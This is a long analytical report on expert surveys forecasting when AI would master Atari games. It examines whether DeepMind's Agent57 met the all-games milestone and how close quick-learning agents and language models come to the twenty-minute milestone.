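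With samples this small, the order in which researchers expected the two Atari milestones is uncertain too. The aggregate curves put the twenty-minute milestone 2.2 years before the all-games milestone, and the median answers that Alexander reports put it five years before, in 2021 rather than 2026. These gaps are weak evidence that researchers thought the twenty-minute milestone was easier. The forecasts are stronger evidence that researchers expected both milestones within about a decade and that few had a precise date in mind.

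### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey in September and October 2019, and in March 2020 they sent a corrected version to some people whose questionnaires had been missing questions. They contacted 2,652 authors from the same two conferences and used forecasts from 296 of them, of whom 36 answered on the all-games milestone. The survey did not include the twenty-minute milestone.

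The all-games item changed in two ways in the 2019 survey. Respondents now had to say when an AI's success would be "achieved and made public", rather than "feasible", the 2016 wording. The condition that the AI have "no game-specific knowledge" was also replaced with a requirement that it learn every game from scratch, explained as "without human demonstrations". The new condition is clearer, but it may also be easier to satisfy. An agent with built-in information about where the hero stands in Montezuma's Revenge, but no recordings of human play, would violate the 2016 condition but might satisfy the 2019 one.

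The new forecasts were earlier, but how much earlier depends on the method.

| Method | 2016 survey | 2019 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 2025.3 | 2023.0 | 2.3 years earlier |
| Median parameters | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | 9.4 years earlier |

In their main text, Zhang and colleagues report the figures from median parameters, so a reader would conclude that researchers had brought their forecasts forward by nearly a decade in just over three years. Averaging the probabilities instead removes most of that change. Nearly all of the disagreement between the two methods is over the 2016 figure, since their 2019 figures are only 1.3 years apart. The 2019 answers were fairly consistent. The median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance after four years, and the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at 80% within five.

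Zhang's team argued that an earlier date in 2019 must mean that beliefs had changed, because a public achievement can't come before the task is feasible. That follows if nothing else about the question changed, but the rule about game knowledge had changed, and so had the fixed years, from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10. People who see a list that starts at one year may well think in shorter periods. The team also tested whether the 2016 and 2019 curves differed by more than chance. Using the curves from median parameters, one test found a significant difference for the all-games item and another did not.

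Only three people answered the all-games item in both surveys. In 2016 they were much more optimistic than the rest, with an aggregate date of about 2019, but by late 2019 they had moved it to the second half of 2021. Their date moved later while the wider group's moved earlier. Three people are too few to represent the field, and because the two surveys mostly recorded the views of different researchers, the wider group's shift may reflect a change of respondents rather than a change of mind.

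Even so, the 2019 forecasts probably reflect real optimism. Whichever method is used, respondents in 2019 thought it would take three to five years to reach a 50% chance of success, compared with at least 8.8 years in 2016. Scores had risen a lot between the two surveys, as Brundage's trend lines had suggested they would.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace's organization, AI Impacts, repeated the 2016 survey in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. It went back to asking when tasks would be feasible, restored the original rule about game-specific knowledge, and kept all 32 of the old items whether or not anyone had met them. This allowed a clean comparison between years, but it also meant that respondents were asked about the all-games item after DeepMind had published Agent57 in March 2020, which outscored the human baseline on all 57 benchmark games.

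Alexander lists the median dates from the 2022 survey next to those from 2016.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| All-games | 2026 (ten years away) | 2027 (five years away) |
| Twenty-minute | 2021 (five years away) | 2027 (five years away) |

The expected date for the all-games milestone barely changed, while the date for the twenty-minute milestone moved six years later, as much time as had passed. Alexander describes the all-games milestone as beating the "best human Atari players", but the respondents saw the original wording about professional testers, a far lower standard.

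For the much larger 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 people responded. Each task received around 250 forecasts, about seven times as many as in 2016, so the sampling error should be less than half as large. Grace and colleagues again combined the answers by averaging probabilities. Their aggregate gave both Atari milestones at least an even chance of being feasible by 2033.

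Neither Atari forecast shifted by a statistically significant amount between 2022 and 2023, based on averages that leave out the most extreme responses. For the all-games milestone, the 2023 average was 0.4 years later, with a 95% interval from 1.8 years earlier to 2.7 years later. For the twenty-minute milestone, it was 1.6 years earlier, with a 95% interval from 3.6 years earlier to 0.4 years later. By contrast, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer over the same period, after a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

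### Future dates after Agent57

If Agent57 met the all-games milestone, which is disputed, the task was already feasible in 2022, but the median respondent that year said 2027. The surveys give little support for the explanation that researchers had looked at Agent57 and judged that it fell short, perhaps because it played only 57 of the several hundred games. Respondents gave similar dates for tasks with a clearer outcome. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and all three judges whom Alexander mentions agreed that this satisfied the World Series of Poker item, but the 2022 respondents also put that item in 2027.

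Respondents may have assumed that a survey about the future would not include milestones that had already been met, so someone who knew about Agent57 might have thought the item meant something harder. Alexander tested this explanation using ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the 2022 survey and, according to the judges, met five more of the survey's milestones. No AI had met those five when people answered, so respondents had no such reason to misread them. They still expected the five to take between four and ten years, which was too long.

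The comparison weakens the trick-question explanation but does not rule it out. Failing to foresee a product that nobody outside one company has tried is a different mistake from failing to recognize a result published two years earlier. Some respondents may not have heard of Agent57. A few answered zero years to items in the survey, so the format allowed that answer.

Alexander suggests that many researchers choose a number that conveys how hard a task sounds. If "five years" means "difficult, but people are making progress", it will seem as suitable in 2022 as it did in 2016. The twenty-minute milestone fits this explanation well, since it was expected to be five years away both times. The all-games milestone fits less well, because the expected wait fell from ten years to five. Across all 32 items, the median expected date moved three years later over the six-year period, half as far as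 it would have if the expected waits had stayed the same.

The all-games dates from 2022 look even stranger when compared with the 2019 survey. Before Agent57 existed, the median respondent given fixed probabilities expected a public success in about four years, around the end of 2023. Two years after Agent57, the median respondent expected the task to become feasible in 2027. Since feasibility can't come after a public success, the second date should have been earlier than the first even if DeepMind had published nothing. The surveys had different respondents and different rules about game knowledge, but it is hard to see how either difference could explain a longer expected wait after a widely reported success.

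The dates from 2022 and 2023 are therefore weak evidence about whether Agent57 met the milestone. Averaging gamma curves weakens this evidence further, because each curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and rises only afterwards, even for a respondent who is sure that the task is already feasible. A separate question asking whether any AI could already do the task would have distinguished researchers who thought Agent57 had not met the milestone from those who had never heard of it.

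## Did Agent57 meet the milestone of beating professional testers on all Atari games?

DeepMind's Agent57, published in March 2020, was the first agent to score above the tester baseline on every game in Atari57. On the most natural reading of the survey item, it either met the all-games milestone or came close enough that a leading lab could have met it within a year. But two of the four published verdicts were negative. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what "professional game testers" and "all Atari games" mean, though there is also some doubt about Agent57's very narrow win at Skiing.

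### How Agent57 works

Before Agent57, the best agents each failed at a handful of games. MuZero beat the tester baseline on 51 of the 57, and R2D2, an agent whose network has a short-term memory, beat it on 52. Never Give Up (NGU) added a reward for novelty to R2D2. It did well at Montezuma's Revenge but beat the baseline on only 51 games, because it failed at some that R2D2 and MuZero could play. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built Agent57 by changing NGU so it could adjust its style of play to each game.

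Like NGU, Agent57 computes a bonus after each decision:

bonus = novelty within this game × novelty over all of training

The first factor depends on how much the current screen differs from earlier screens stored during the same playthrough, and it shrinks quickly as the agent revisits the same places. The second shrinks slowly throughout training, and the program keeps it between 1 and 5. The agent therefore gets up to five times as much reward for entering a room for the first time in a playthrough if it has rarely seen that room before. It still gets some reward the first time it enters a familiar room in each playthrough, which helps because it often has to cross familiar rooms to reach new ones.

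The agent then learns 32 policies (rules for choosing actions) side by side. Policy number j tries to collect as much as it can of

game reward + β_j × bonus

where β_j runs from 0, for a policy that cares only about points, to 0.3, for the most exploratory one. Each policy also has its own discount factor, from 0.9999 at the reward-seeking end to 0.99 at the exploratory end. A reward 1,000 decisions away keeps about 90% of its value with the first setting and almost none with the second. The reward-seeking policies need this long view because points can be rare and late, whereas the novelty bonus arrives all the time.

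NGU used one network to estimate the value of reward and bonus together. Agent57 has two networks, one for each, and adds their estimates:

Q(s, a) = Q_reward(s, a) + β_j × Q_bonus(s, a)

The team used a toy problem to show why separate networks matter. An empty room of 15 by 15 squares contains one coin, and picking it up earns one point and ends the episode. A policy rewarded for points should go straight to the coin, while one rewarded for novelty should visit every other square and avoid the coin. When the novelty bonus was large, a single network could not represent both policies, and the one rewarded for points struggled to learn this simple task. Using two networks made the agent far more robust. The Atari game Surround poses a similar problem, since trapping the opponent earns a point but sends the player back to the start. NGU scored −9.3 on Surround, barely better than random play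 at −10, while NGU with separate networks scored 9.8 out of a possible 10.

Agent57 also has to decide which of its 32 policies to use. It treats this as a bandit problem, named after the gambler who faces a row of slot machines and has to find the one that pays best. At the start of each playthrough, the program computes for every policy

average recent game score + c × √(1/n)

where n is the number of recent playthroughs that used the policy and c is a constant. It picks the policy with the highest total. The second term is large for policies it has hardly tried, so they get another chance. During training the program also ignores the rule half of the time and picks a policy at random. The best choice can change as the agent improves. In Gravitar and Beam Rider, for example, Agent57 began with exploratory policies and later moved to ones that look further ahead.

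Agent57 needed both the bandit and the separate networks, as results at Skiing and Surround show. R2D2 with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 scored −4,596 at Skiing, not far from the human score of −4,337, but the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of games. The bandit lets an agent use a high discount factor at Skiing and a lower one in other games. NGU with separate networks but no bandit scored −19,818 at Skiing, which is worse than random play. NGU with the bandit but no separate networks scored −4,052 at Skiing, but again lost badly at Surround.

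The last change was to train the network's memory on sequences of 160 decisions (about eleven seconds of play) instead of 80 (about five seconds). Agent57 scored 44,200 at Solaris with the longer sequences and 17,254 with the shorter ones.

### Scores on the hardest games

MIT Technology Review reported that Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Solaris and Skiing had been especially tough for earlier agents. The table gives the scores for these games and for Private Eye, where Agent57's margin was also small.

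| Game | Random play | Human | NGU | MuZero | Agent57 | Agent57, human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 19,094 | 0 | 9,352 | 197% |
| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 15,334 | 0 | 18,756 | 284% |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 7,254 | 57 | 44,200 | 387% |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −24,271 | −29,968 | −4,203 | 101% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100,314 | 15,300 | 79,716 | 115% |

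Agent57 matched or beat the human baseline on all 57 games, though other agents did better on some measures. NGU scored twice as much at Montezuma's Revenge, and MuZero had a higher mean (5,662% against 4,766%) and a higher median across the benchmark. The team measured consistency with a capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as exactly 100% before averaging, so an agent can reach 100% only by at least matching the baseline on every game. Agent57's capped mean was 100% and MuZero's was 89.9%.

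The claim is false if Agent57 fell short on even one game, and it beat the human score at Skiing by only 134 points, about 1% of the distance between random play and the human. Its score is an average over six training runs, with a reported spread of 608 points. If that figure is the standard deviation between runs, the standard error of the average is 608 / √6, or about 248 points, nearly twice the margin. The team also reported the best average that the agent reached at any time during training, which tends to overstate the performance of an agent whose scores go up and down. The human score is uncertain too, since the 2015 tester played only about 20 episodes of each game. Agent57 and the human were roughly level at Skiing, and these numbers are too uncertain to tell with confidence which was better. Private Eye has the same problem, with a margin of about 10,000 points and a standard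 error of about 12,000.

The human score was much harder to beat at Skiing than at most games. The best possible score is −3,272, and the human's score was much closer to that than to the score from random play.

### Forty-two years of practice

Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play per game. The remaining six took much longer. Skiing took 78 billion frames, which is about 41 years of nonstop play at 60 frames a second. The 2015 tester had practiced for two hours, so Agent57 needed roughly 180,000 times as much practice to match the tester's score at Skiing.

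Another DeepMind team (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022) presented MEME, an agent based on Agent57, in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*. MEME passed the tester baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. Agent57 had used 78 billion frames, 200 times as many.

The figure of 200 compares the number of frames each agent needed on its slowest game. When the agents are compared game by game, MEME needed 63 times fewer frames on average. The median reduction was 35-fold, and the range was from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing. Much of the figure of 200 is therefore due to Agent57's extreme slowness on a few games.

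MEME learns more from each piece of experience than Agent57 does. When Agent57 plays with one of its 32 policies, it trains only that policy on the result, while MEME trains all 32. MEME also uses new information sooner, because it computes its training targets from the current network. Agents of this kind usually compute them from an old copy, which they refresh only occasionally, because constantly shifting targets can make learning unstable. To stay stable, MEME ignores any sample that would push an estimate further from the old copy's estimate when the gap is already large. Kapturowski and colleagues found that removing both the current-network targets and this safeguard reduced performance more than removing any other component.

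MEME's results also remove most of the doubt about Agent57's narrow wins. The team repeatedly drew three of MEME's six training runs for each game and counted the games above the human score. The 95% interval for that count was 57 to 57. The 5th percentile of MEME's scores was 119% of the human score. Results were similar with "sticky actions", where the emulator sometimes repeats the previous action so that an agent can't rely on memorizing an exact sequence of moves. MEME is not a fully independent check, since it came from the same company and some of the same people. But it also beat the human score on Skiing, with a small fraction of Agent57's practice, which makes luck a less likely explanation for Agent57's win there.

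None of this practice counts against the all-games milestone, which sets no limit on training.

### Did it beat professional testers?

On 1 April 2020 Grace, who had led the 2016 survey, checked Agent57 against the item's wording. She asked separately whether DeepMind did or could outperform professional game testers, do so without game-specific knowledge, and do so on all Atari games. She also asked whether anything else was wrong with the result. She included "or could" because the item is only about whether the task is feasible.

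She concluded that Agent57 beat professional testers on at least 49 games and probably on the other eight. The survey item supports her conclusion because its footnote cites the 2015 paper in which DeepMind reported the tester's scores. Someone who wrote or answered the question with that paper in mind would naturally take its tester as the standard. On Frostbite, the only game the item names, the human score is 4,335 and Agent57's is 541,281.

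Agent57 had up to 30 minutes a game, while the tester had five. Where scores grow in proportion to time, an agent could therefore get about 600% just by playing at the tester's level. Agent57 scored below 600% on 17 of the 57 games. Extra time doesn't help in several of those, such as Pong, Bowling and Skiing, because the game ends at a fixed point. In others, such as Asteroids and River Raid, a tester with half an hour might have come closer to Agent57 or even beaten it, depending on how often the tester was still alive after five minutes. The published averages don't show that. This flaw in the standard comparison also affects other agents of the period, but it makes the claim that Agent57 outperformed the tester a little less secure than the table of scores suggests.

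Testers are also far from the best human players. Grace quickly searched online and found high scores above the baseline for a few games. Toromanoff's team put the median world record at about 4,400% of the tester's level, while Agent57's median score was 1,933%. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that all agents of the time were far from optimal play in some games. Agent57 would therefore have failed a milestone about beating record holders, but the survey's milestone only required beating professional testers.

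### Did it use game-specific knowledge?

Grace thought not, "under likely meanings of this somewhat ambiguous term", but said she didn't know much about the technical details and wanted to hear from people who did.

The details mostly support her. Agent57 used the same hyperparameters (the settings that researchers choose before training) for all 57 games, and it used no recordings of human play. It chose from all 18 joystick actions in every game, without the small hint of being told which ones matter in the many games that use fewer. It also didn't use the lost-life signal, which DQN had used in training and Toromanoff's team regarded as game-specific knowledge. The bandit ends up with different policies for different games, but it learns which ones to use from the scores.

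The team trained a separate network for each game, as DeepMind had done with DQN. The item's wording doesn't require a single network that plays all 57 games, though some readers may feel that a truly general agent should have one. Kapturowski and colleagues name this as a goal for future work.

Go-Explore, a rival method that also reached human level across the benchmark, is harder to judge. It relied on a way of shrinking the screen image that Kapturowski's team describes as "highly specific to Atari". Strictly speaking, knowledge about Atari games in general is not knowledge about one game, so Go-Explore might still pass. Agent57 has a stronger case, although researchers had spent years developing methods on these same 57 games, which could have indirectly built some knowledge of the games into those methods.

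### Does 57 count as all?

Agent57 played 57 of the hundreds of Atari 2600 games. Grace guessed that respondents meant either the 57-game benchmark or all games for that console, not every game ever associated with Atari. If they meant the benchmark, Agent57 satisfies the clause. If they meant every Atari 2600 game, the case that it does depends on generalizing from the 57 it played.

In 2012, Bellemare's team drew 50 games at random from 123 eligible ones. Grace argued that success on a random sample is good evidence of success on the rest, and that the eligibility rules shouldn't have made the sample unusually easy. She counted 55 of the 57 games as coming from the 2012 list. The true number is at most 54, because Pitfall!, Solaris and Surround are not on that list. Five of those 54 are games that Bellemare's team chose for tuning, which leaves at most 49 drawn at random.

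How much can 49 wins out of 49 support? Suppose that Agent57 would fail at K of the 123 eligible games. The chance that a random draw of 49 misses all K of them is

C(123 − K, 49) / C(123, 49)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m games from n.

| Games that Agent57 would fail, out of 123 | Chance that a random 49 includes none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 4% |

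By the usual 5% standard, Agent57's success on every game in the sample rules out six or more failures among the remaining games, but not five. The sample is good evidence that failures are rare but poor evidence that there are none, which is what the milestone requires.

The calculation also assumes that nobody adapted the agent to the sample, but researchers had eight years to study these games, find the ones their agents couldn't play, and invent remedies. NGU, R2D2 and MuZero each failed at five or six of the 57, around 10%, and DeepMind designed Agent57 with those failures in mind. A similar failure rate on the other 74 or so eligible games would mean failing at seven or eight, each possibly hard in some new way. There is some evidence for this, since the three games from outside the 2012 list are all among the ten that Puigdomènech Badia's team called "challenging". However, people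 may have added those three to the benchmark because they were interesting and difficult.

Grace raised this objection herself, but she thought it unlikely that a different set of games would have needed methods so different that a lab would take more than a year to find them. The milestone only has to be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could have built, in less than a year, a system that would win at every Atari 2600 game, even if Agent57 itself would not. If Agent57 would have failed at five or ten of the other games, DeepMind would have had a year to fix those failures, and it had just fixed six of NGU's failures while keeping NGU's 51 successes.

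Computing power would not have been an obstacle. Each training run used one graphics processor for learning and 256 copies of the game, each running at about 260 steps a second. At that speed, 78 billion frames take about three days to two weeks, depending on whether a step means four frames or one. A lab could have repeated such a run many times within a year and trained on different games at the same time.

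Grace's last question was whether anything was wrong with the result. She answered that she knew of nothing but would wait a few weeks to see. Overall, she judged that the task was more likely than not feasible, which seems right and perhaps a little cautious after MEME. The claim is now solid for the 57 benchmark games. It probably also holds for every Atari 2600 game, but that is still a judgement about work nobody has done.

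### Four verdicts

Zhang and colleagues also counted the milestone as achieved. Two later judges did not.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 of the survey's milestones and marked the all-games milestone false. He found "feasible" hard to apply, so he counted a milestone only if an AI had publicly met it by February 2023. He admitted that this was conservative and his verdicts "a little subjective". But the stricter test can't explain his Atari verdict, because DeepMind had published Agent57 nearly three years earlier.

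Levermore's reasons are hard to establish. The post refers readers to a separate appendix for them, and neither the post nor the comments on *Scoring forecasts* explain the Atari verdict. Alexander questioned seven other verdicts in the comments, and Levermore changed two of them, but nobody asked about Atari. Levermore doesn't seem to have overlooked Agent57, since in one reply he describes asking ChatGPT to imagine watching it play Montezuma's Revenge. He may have taken "all Atari games" to mean several hundred games. He did read another item strictly, changing StarCraft to false after Alexander's comments because he thought "the best human players" should mean the very best and not just professionals.

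Alexander marked the milestone as not yet met in an essay later that year. He describes it as beating the best human players, and by that standard he is correct, because Agent57 was far from the world records. But the survey asked about professional testers, and he doesn't discuss them or Agent57.

| Judge | Standard applied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, April 2020 | Feasible for a leading lab; professional testers | More likely than not met |
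| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | Achieved | Met |
| Levermore, March 2023 | Publicly met by February 2023 | Not met |
| Alexander, 2023 | Beating the best human players | Not met |

The verdicts are split two to two, but they don't deserve equal weight. Grace quoted the full question and explained her reasoning clause by clause. Alexander answered a different question. Levermore's verdict might rest on a good argument about the word "all", but that argument isn't stated, so the verdict gives others little reason to change their minds.

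The verdict also affects how accurate the 2016 forecasters appear. Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for their median forecasts, after his corrections. For the all-games milestone, he took their forecast as a 10% chance by the cutoff. His verdict of false gives a squared error of 0.01, while a verdict of true would give 0.81 and raise the average by 0.80 / 32, or 0.025. The forecasters' score would then be about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

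### How early was March 2020?

If Agent57 met the milestone, it did so earlier than every date that researchers forecast before its publication. The size of the gap depends mostly on how analysts combined the survey answers.

| Forecast | Date of an even chance | How far ahead March 2020 was |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, average of probabilities | Early 2025 | About 5 years |
| 2016 survey, median answers | 2026 | About 6 years |
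| 2016 survey, median parameters | Late 2033 | About 13½ years |
| 2019 survey, average of probabilities | Start of 2023 | Just under 3 years |
| 2019 survey, median parameters | Spring 2024 | About 4 years |

These gaps are minimums for the 2016 forecasts, because the task must have become feasible before DeepMind published its success. The 2019 forecasts were about a public achievement, so March 2020 is the right date for them.

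An event should happen before the date forecasters give it an even chance about half of the time, so an early result doesn't prove that they were wrong. The probability they gave to success by March 2020 is a fairer measure. The average of the 2016 forecasts gave a 25% chance of success by the summer of 2019, which makes Agent57 a mild surprise. Among respondents asked for the date with a 10% chance, the median answer was 2021, which implies a chance of a little under 10% by March 2020. The curve from median parameters gives only about 2%, but it fits the answers poorly.

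Someone who distrusts Agent57's result at Skiing could instead date the milestone to MEME in 2022. That is still more than two years before the earliest date from the 2016 survey, but only months before the earliest date from the 2019 survey.

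## Can an AI learn half of the Atari games in twenty minutes of play?

No AI appears to have publicly met the twenty-minute milestone. Agents that learn each game from scratch come close to the tester's level on a favorable set of games, but they use more than five times as much play. Language models can now write programs that beat the tester at a single game after roughly twenty minutes of play, but their training data probably included text about the games. It is harder to judge whether a leading lab could meet the milestone, partly because few people have measured how well novices play.

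### The Frostbite comparison

The twenty-minute item in the survey by Grace and colleagues cites a criticism of DQN from cognitive science. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) accepts that DQN was a significant advance but argues that it may learn very differently from people. Its main example is Frostbite, a game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Only the white floes add a piece. The player must also stay out of the water, avoid polar bears and snow geese, and reach the finished igloo before time runs out.

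The table gives scores as a plain share of the tester's score, so random play gets about 1.5% and not 0%.

| Player | Amount of play | Share of the tester's score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | None | About 1.5% |
| DQN | 924 hours | Under 10% |
| DQN with prioritized replay | 2 hours | Under 3.5% |
| DQN with prioritized replay | 116 hours | 19% |
| DQN with prioritized replay | 231 hours | 46% |
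| DQN with prioritized replay | End of training | 83% |
| Two of the authors | 15–20 minutes | About 100% or more |

Prioritized replay makes DQN train more often on the experiences it predicted badly. Even with this improvement, the agent was barely better than random play after two hours, six times the milestone's time limit.

The two authors watched videos of expert play for two minutes and then practiced on an online emulator. Within 15 to 20 minutes in total, they scored about as well as the tester or better. The survey's twenty-minute limit probably comes from this result.

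This was an informal test of two people who were writing about the game, and the videos gave them a head start. But those facts can't explain so large a gap. If ordinary people took ten times as long as these two did, they would need a little over three hours, while the improved DQN was still below half of the tester's score after 231 hours.

Lake's team suggested that people quickly form a theory of what the game's objects are, how they affect each other and what the player is supposed to achieve. DQN depends on the points it gets for each floe, whereas a person can see the igloo growing and guess the goal.

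### How quickly people learn new games

An experiment with more games and players kept people from using some of their prior knowledge. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis et al., 2021) compared people and learning programs on 90 small video games. Each person played six of them for $3.50 plus a performance bonus of up to $1. Both people and programs saw every object as a plain colored block, so nobody could recognize a key or a monster by its shape. Players had to learn what each block did by touching it.

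*Reason to Play* (2026) compares people, reinforcement learning agents and language models that reason at length before they act. Across seven games, people won at least once on 76% of the levels they tried, and their first win typically took about 73 steps. The reinforcement learning agents usually needed ten to a hundred times as many steps on the levels they solved. One relative of DQN took a median of 23,940 steps on a game called Zelda. The best language models needed about as many steps as people, and one of them, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 87% of the levels.

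The gap that Lake and colleagues described is therefore real for agents that learn from scratch, but it has largely closed for language models in games that can be won with a few dozen well-chosen moves. These results don't carry over directly to Atari, where scores also depend on thousands of quick reactions.

### Twenty minutes in decisions

At 60 frames a second, twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames. Most agents choose an action once every four frames, which gives them 18,000 decisions.

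Researchers usually measure quick learning with Atari 100k, which a team led by Łukasz Kaiser introduced in 2020. It allows 100,000 decisions, or 400,000 frames, on each of 26 games. That is 1 hour and 51 minutes of play per game, about 5.6 times the milestone's twenty-minute limit and close to the tester's two hours of practice.

The 26 games exclude those that need advanced exploration or a long memory, such as Montezuma's Revenge. Half of Atari57, rounded up, is 29 games, so an agent could win all 26 and still be three short.

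Researchers compare agents by their scores after all 100,000 decisions, and many papers report only averages. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) counts the games on which each agent passes the human score, which is the right kind of measure for this milestone. But it counts them after 100,000 decisions, and an agent may pass that score on far fewer games after 18,000.

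### How the quick learners work

Kaiser's team built an agent called SimPLe that learns to predict the next screen and the next reward. Once its predictions are good enough, it can practice inside this imitation of the game, which doesn't count toward the 100,000 decisions. EfficientZero, from 2021, uses a learned model to plan several moves ahead before it acts, predicting the consequences of its actions in a compressed form instead of predicting every pixel.

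BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster"), from 2023, is a distant descendant of DQN that has no such model to practice in but learns much more from each decision than DQN does. At its best setting, BBF adjusts its network eight times per decision, 32 times as often as DQN, which adjusts its network once every four decisions. BBF's network is also much larger. A large network that trains so heavily on so little play tends to fit its early experience too closely, so BBF periodically resets part of the network and lets it relearn from stored play. BBF also learns to predict a compressed version of future screens, which gives it something to learn from at every step, even when the score doesn't change.

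Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, tried to improve BBF in two ways, by widening the network and by training five networks side by side and averaging their estimates. Averaging partly cancels out the networks' separate errors. To save computing time, they ran every version with two adjustments per decision. They reported the interquartile mean, the average human-normalized score of the middle half of all runs.

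| Agent | Network parameters | Interquartile mean | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | 39 million | 84% | 1 |
| BBF with a wider network | 210 million | 72% | 14 times |
| Five BBF networks | 195 million | 96% | 8 times |

Increasing size alone made the agent worse. The five networks did better than BBF on 15 of the 26 games, and the middle half of their runs scored almost as high as the tester's average.

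Agents with learned models have also improved. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) presents EMERALD, which performs about as well as the earlier agents Δ-IRIS and DIAMOND but trains more efficiently. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalized score of 110.4% for a single model that plays all 26 games, compared with 114.2% for STORM, which uses a separate model for each game. These percentages are probably ordinary averages, which a few easy games can inflate. If so, they are not comparable with the interquartile means above.

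With an interquartile mean of 96%, the agent seems to have beaten the tester on roughly half of the 26 games, and perhaps fewer, since very high scores tend to raise even this kind of average. It also had 5.6 times the permitted play and a favorable selection of games. If the milestone required beating the tester, agents of this kind would almost certainly fail it.

Agents might do better after 18,000 decisions than their current learning curves show, because researchers tune resets and other settings for runs of 100,000 decisions. A lab that wanted to meet the milestone would tune those settings for the shorter run.

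### Who is a novice, and which half?

The milestone requires beating novices, whose level could be almost anywhere below the tester's. The first-time player in the 2012 ALE work scored far below the tester at Asterix and Boxing, while Lake's two coauthors matched the tester at Frostbite after twenty minutes. A good Atari 100k agent may already beat novices on half of the games after 18,000 decisions if they play like the 2012 beginner, but if they play like the coauthors, the milestone is nearly as hard as beating the tester.

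Part of this difference comes from practice. The item gives the AI twenty minutes but sets no practice time for the novices. Equal practice seems the fairest reading, since the item came out of a comparison of learning speed.

A lab could settle the matter by having 20 people who had never played the games spend 20 minutes on each of the 57. That would take 380 hours of play, which would cost little compared with training a leading AI model.

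This milestone is easier to assess than the all-games one, because a random sample of games is enough to estimate the share on which an agent beats novices. If an agent beat novices on 35 of 49 randomly chosen games, a 95% interval for its share of wins on the full list would run from about 59% to 84%, which is entirely above half. The 26 games of Atari 100k aren't a random sample, because researchers chose them partly for being easier.

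### Language models at the joystick

A language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and many current ones also accept images. Such a model could in principle play a game it has never practiced, because its training already covered what ladders and enemies are.

Early attempts went badly. *Atari-GPT* (2024) tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and Claude 3 Haiku and concluded that they could not yet play Atari games without training. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) tried GPT-4o on seven games where rewards are rare. In Freeway, Gravitar and Solaris, it matched or beat a Rainbow agent trained for hundreds of thousands of steps. In Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, GPT-4o correctly identified what to do, such as fetching the key or jumping over a pit, but repeatedly failed to do it.

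Newer models still have this problem. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 games. The researchers explained the rules and controls to each model and paused the game while the model chose its next one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. Most models did better than random play, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ranked highest. But for 16 of the games, the researchers also had an agent trained on that specific game, and these agents came first on 14 of them.

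The models had the most trouble with motion. On multiple-choice questions about how things were moving in short sequences of frames, they were right 47% to 74% of the time. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, GPT-5.4 described a car as still to the right of the chicken when the car had already passed to the left. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

*AtariBench* has no human scores, and labs have released stronger models since. It also tests a different ability from the one in the milestone. Each run lasts 30 seconds, and the model normally sees only its last three turns and the last three that changed the score, so it has little chance to improve with practice.

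When a model is shown the full history of a 30-second run, the input can grow to more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments and image pieces that a model reads). Twenty minutes is 40 times as long, so at the same rate the history would exceed 4 million tokens. In the three games where Fu and colleagues compared the two methods, the full history usually didn't raise scores even over 30 seconds. A model that plays directly would therefore have difficulty using twenty minutes of experience unless it could condense what it had learned.

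### Language models that write the player

A language model can condense experience by reading a record of play and writing a program that chooses the actions, so the model doesn't have to react to every frame itself.

In *PoE-World* (2025), Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues had a language model write many small programs that each predict one part of a game's behavior. Together these form a model of the game, which a separate planner uses to choose moves. The team reported that the system played Pong and Montezuma's Revenge efficiently after only a few observations. But in a later comparison by another group, *PoE-World* scored −17 at Pong even though it had a 650-step recording of human play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the standard reference scores for Pong as −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for the human player.

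That later comparison comes from *Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026), which dropped the planner and had the language model write the controller directly. The controller plays a game, the model revises the code based on what happened, and this repeats for up to 20 games. In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle toward the ball's current position and kept arriving late. The model changed one line to aim at where the ball would be five steps later and made the paddle's movements more precise. The score rose from −8 to +18, out of a possible 21, after 25,312 steps.

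The team tested six games. The written controllers outscored a standard reinforcement learning method trained for 100,000 steps on all six, and beat the same method trained for 20 million steps on three. But these are the best scores from each run, and 72% of all the games played scored lower than an earlier one in the same run. The controllers also did not have to interpret the screen, because other software gave them a labeled list of objects with their positions and speeds.

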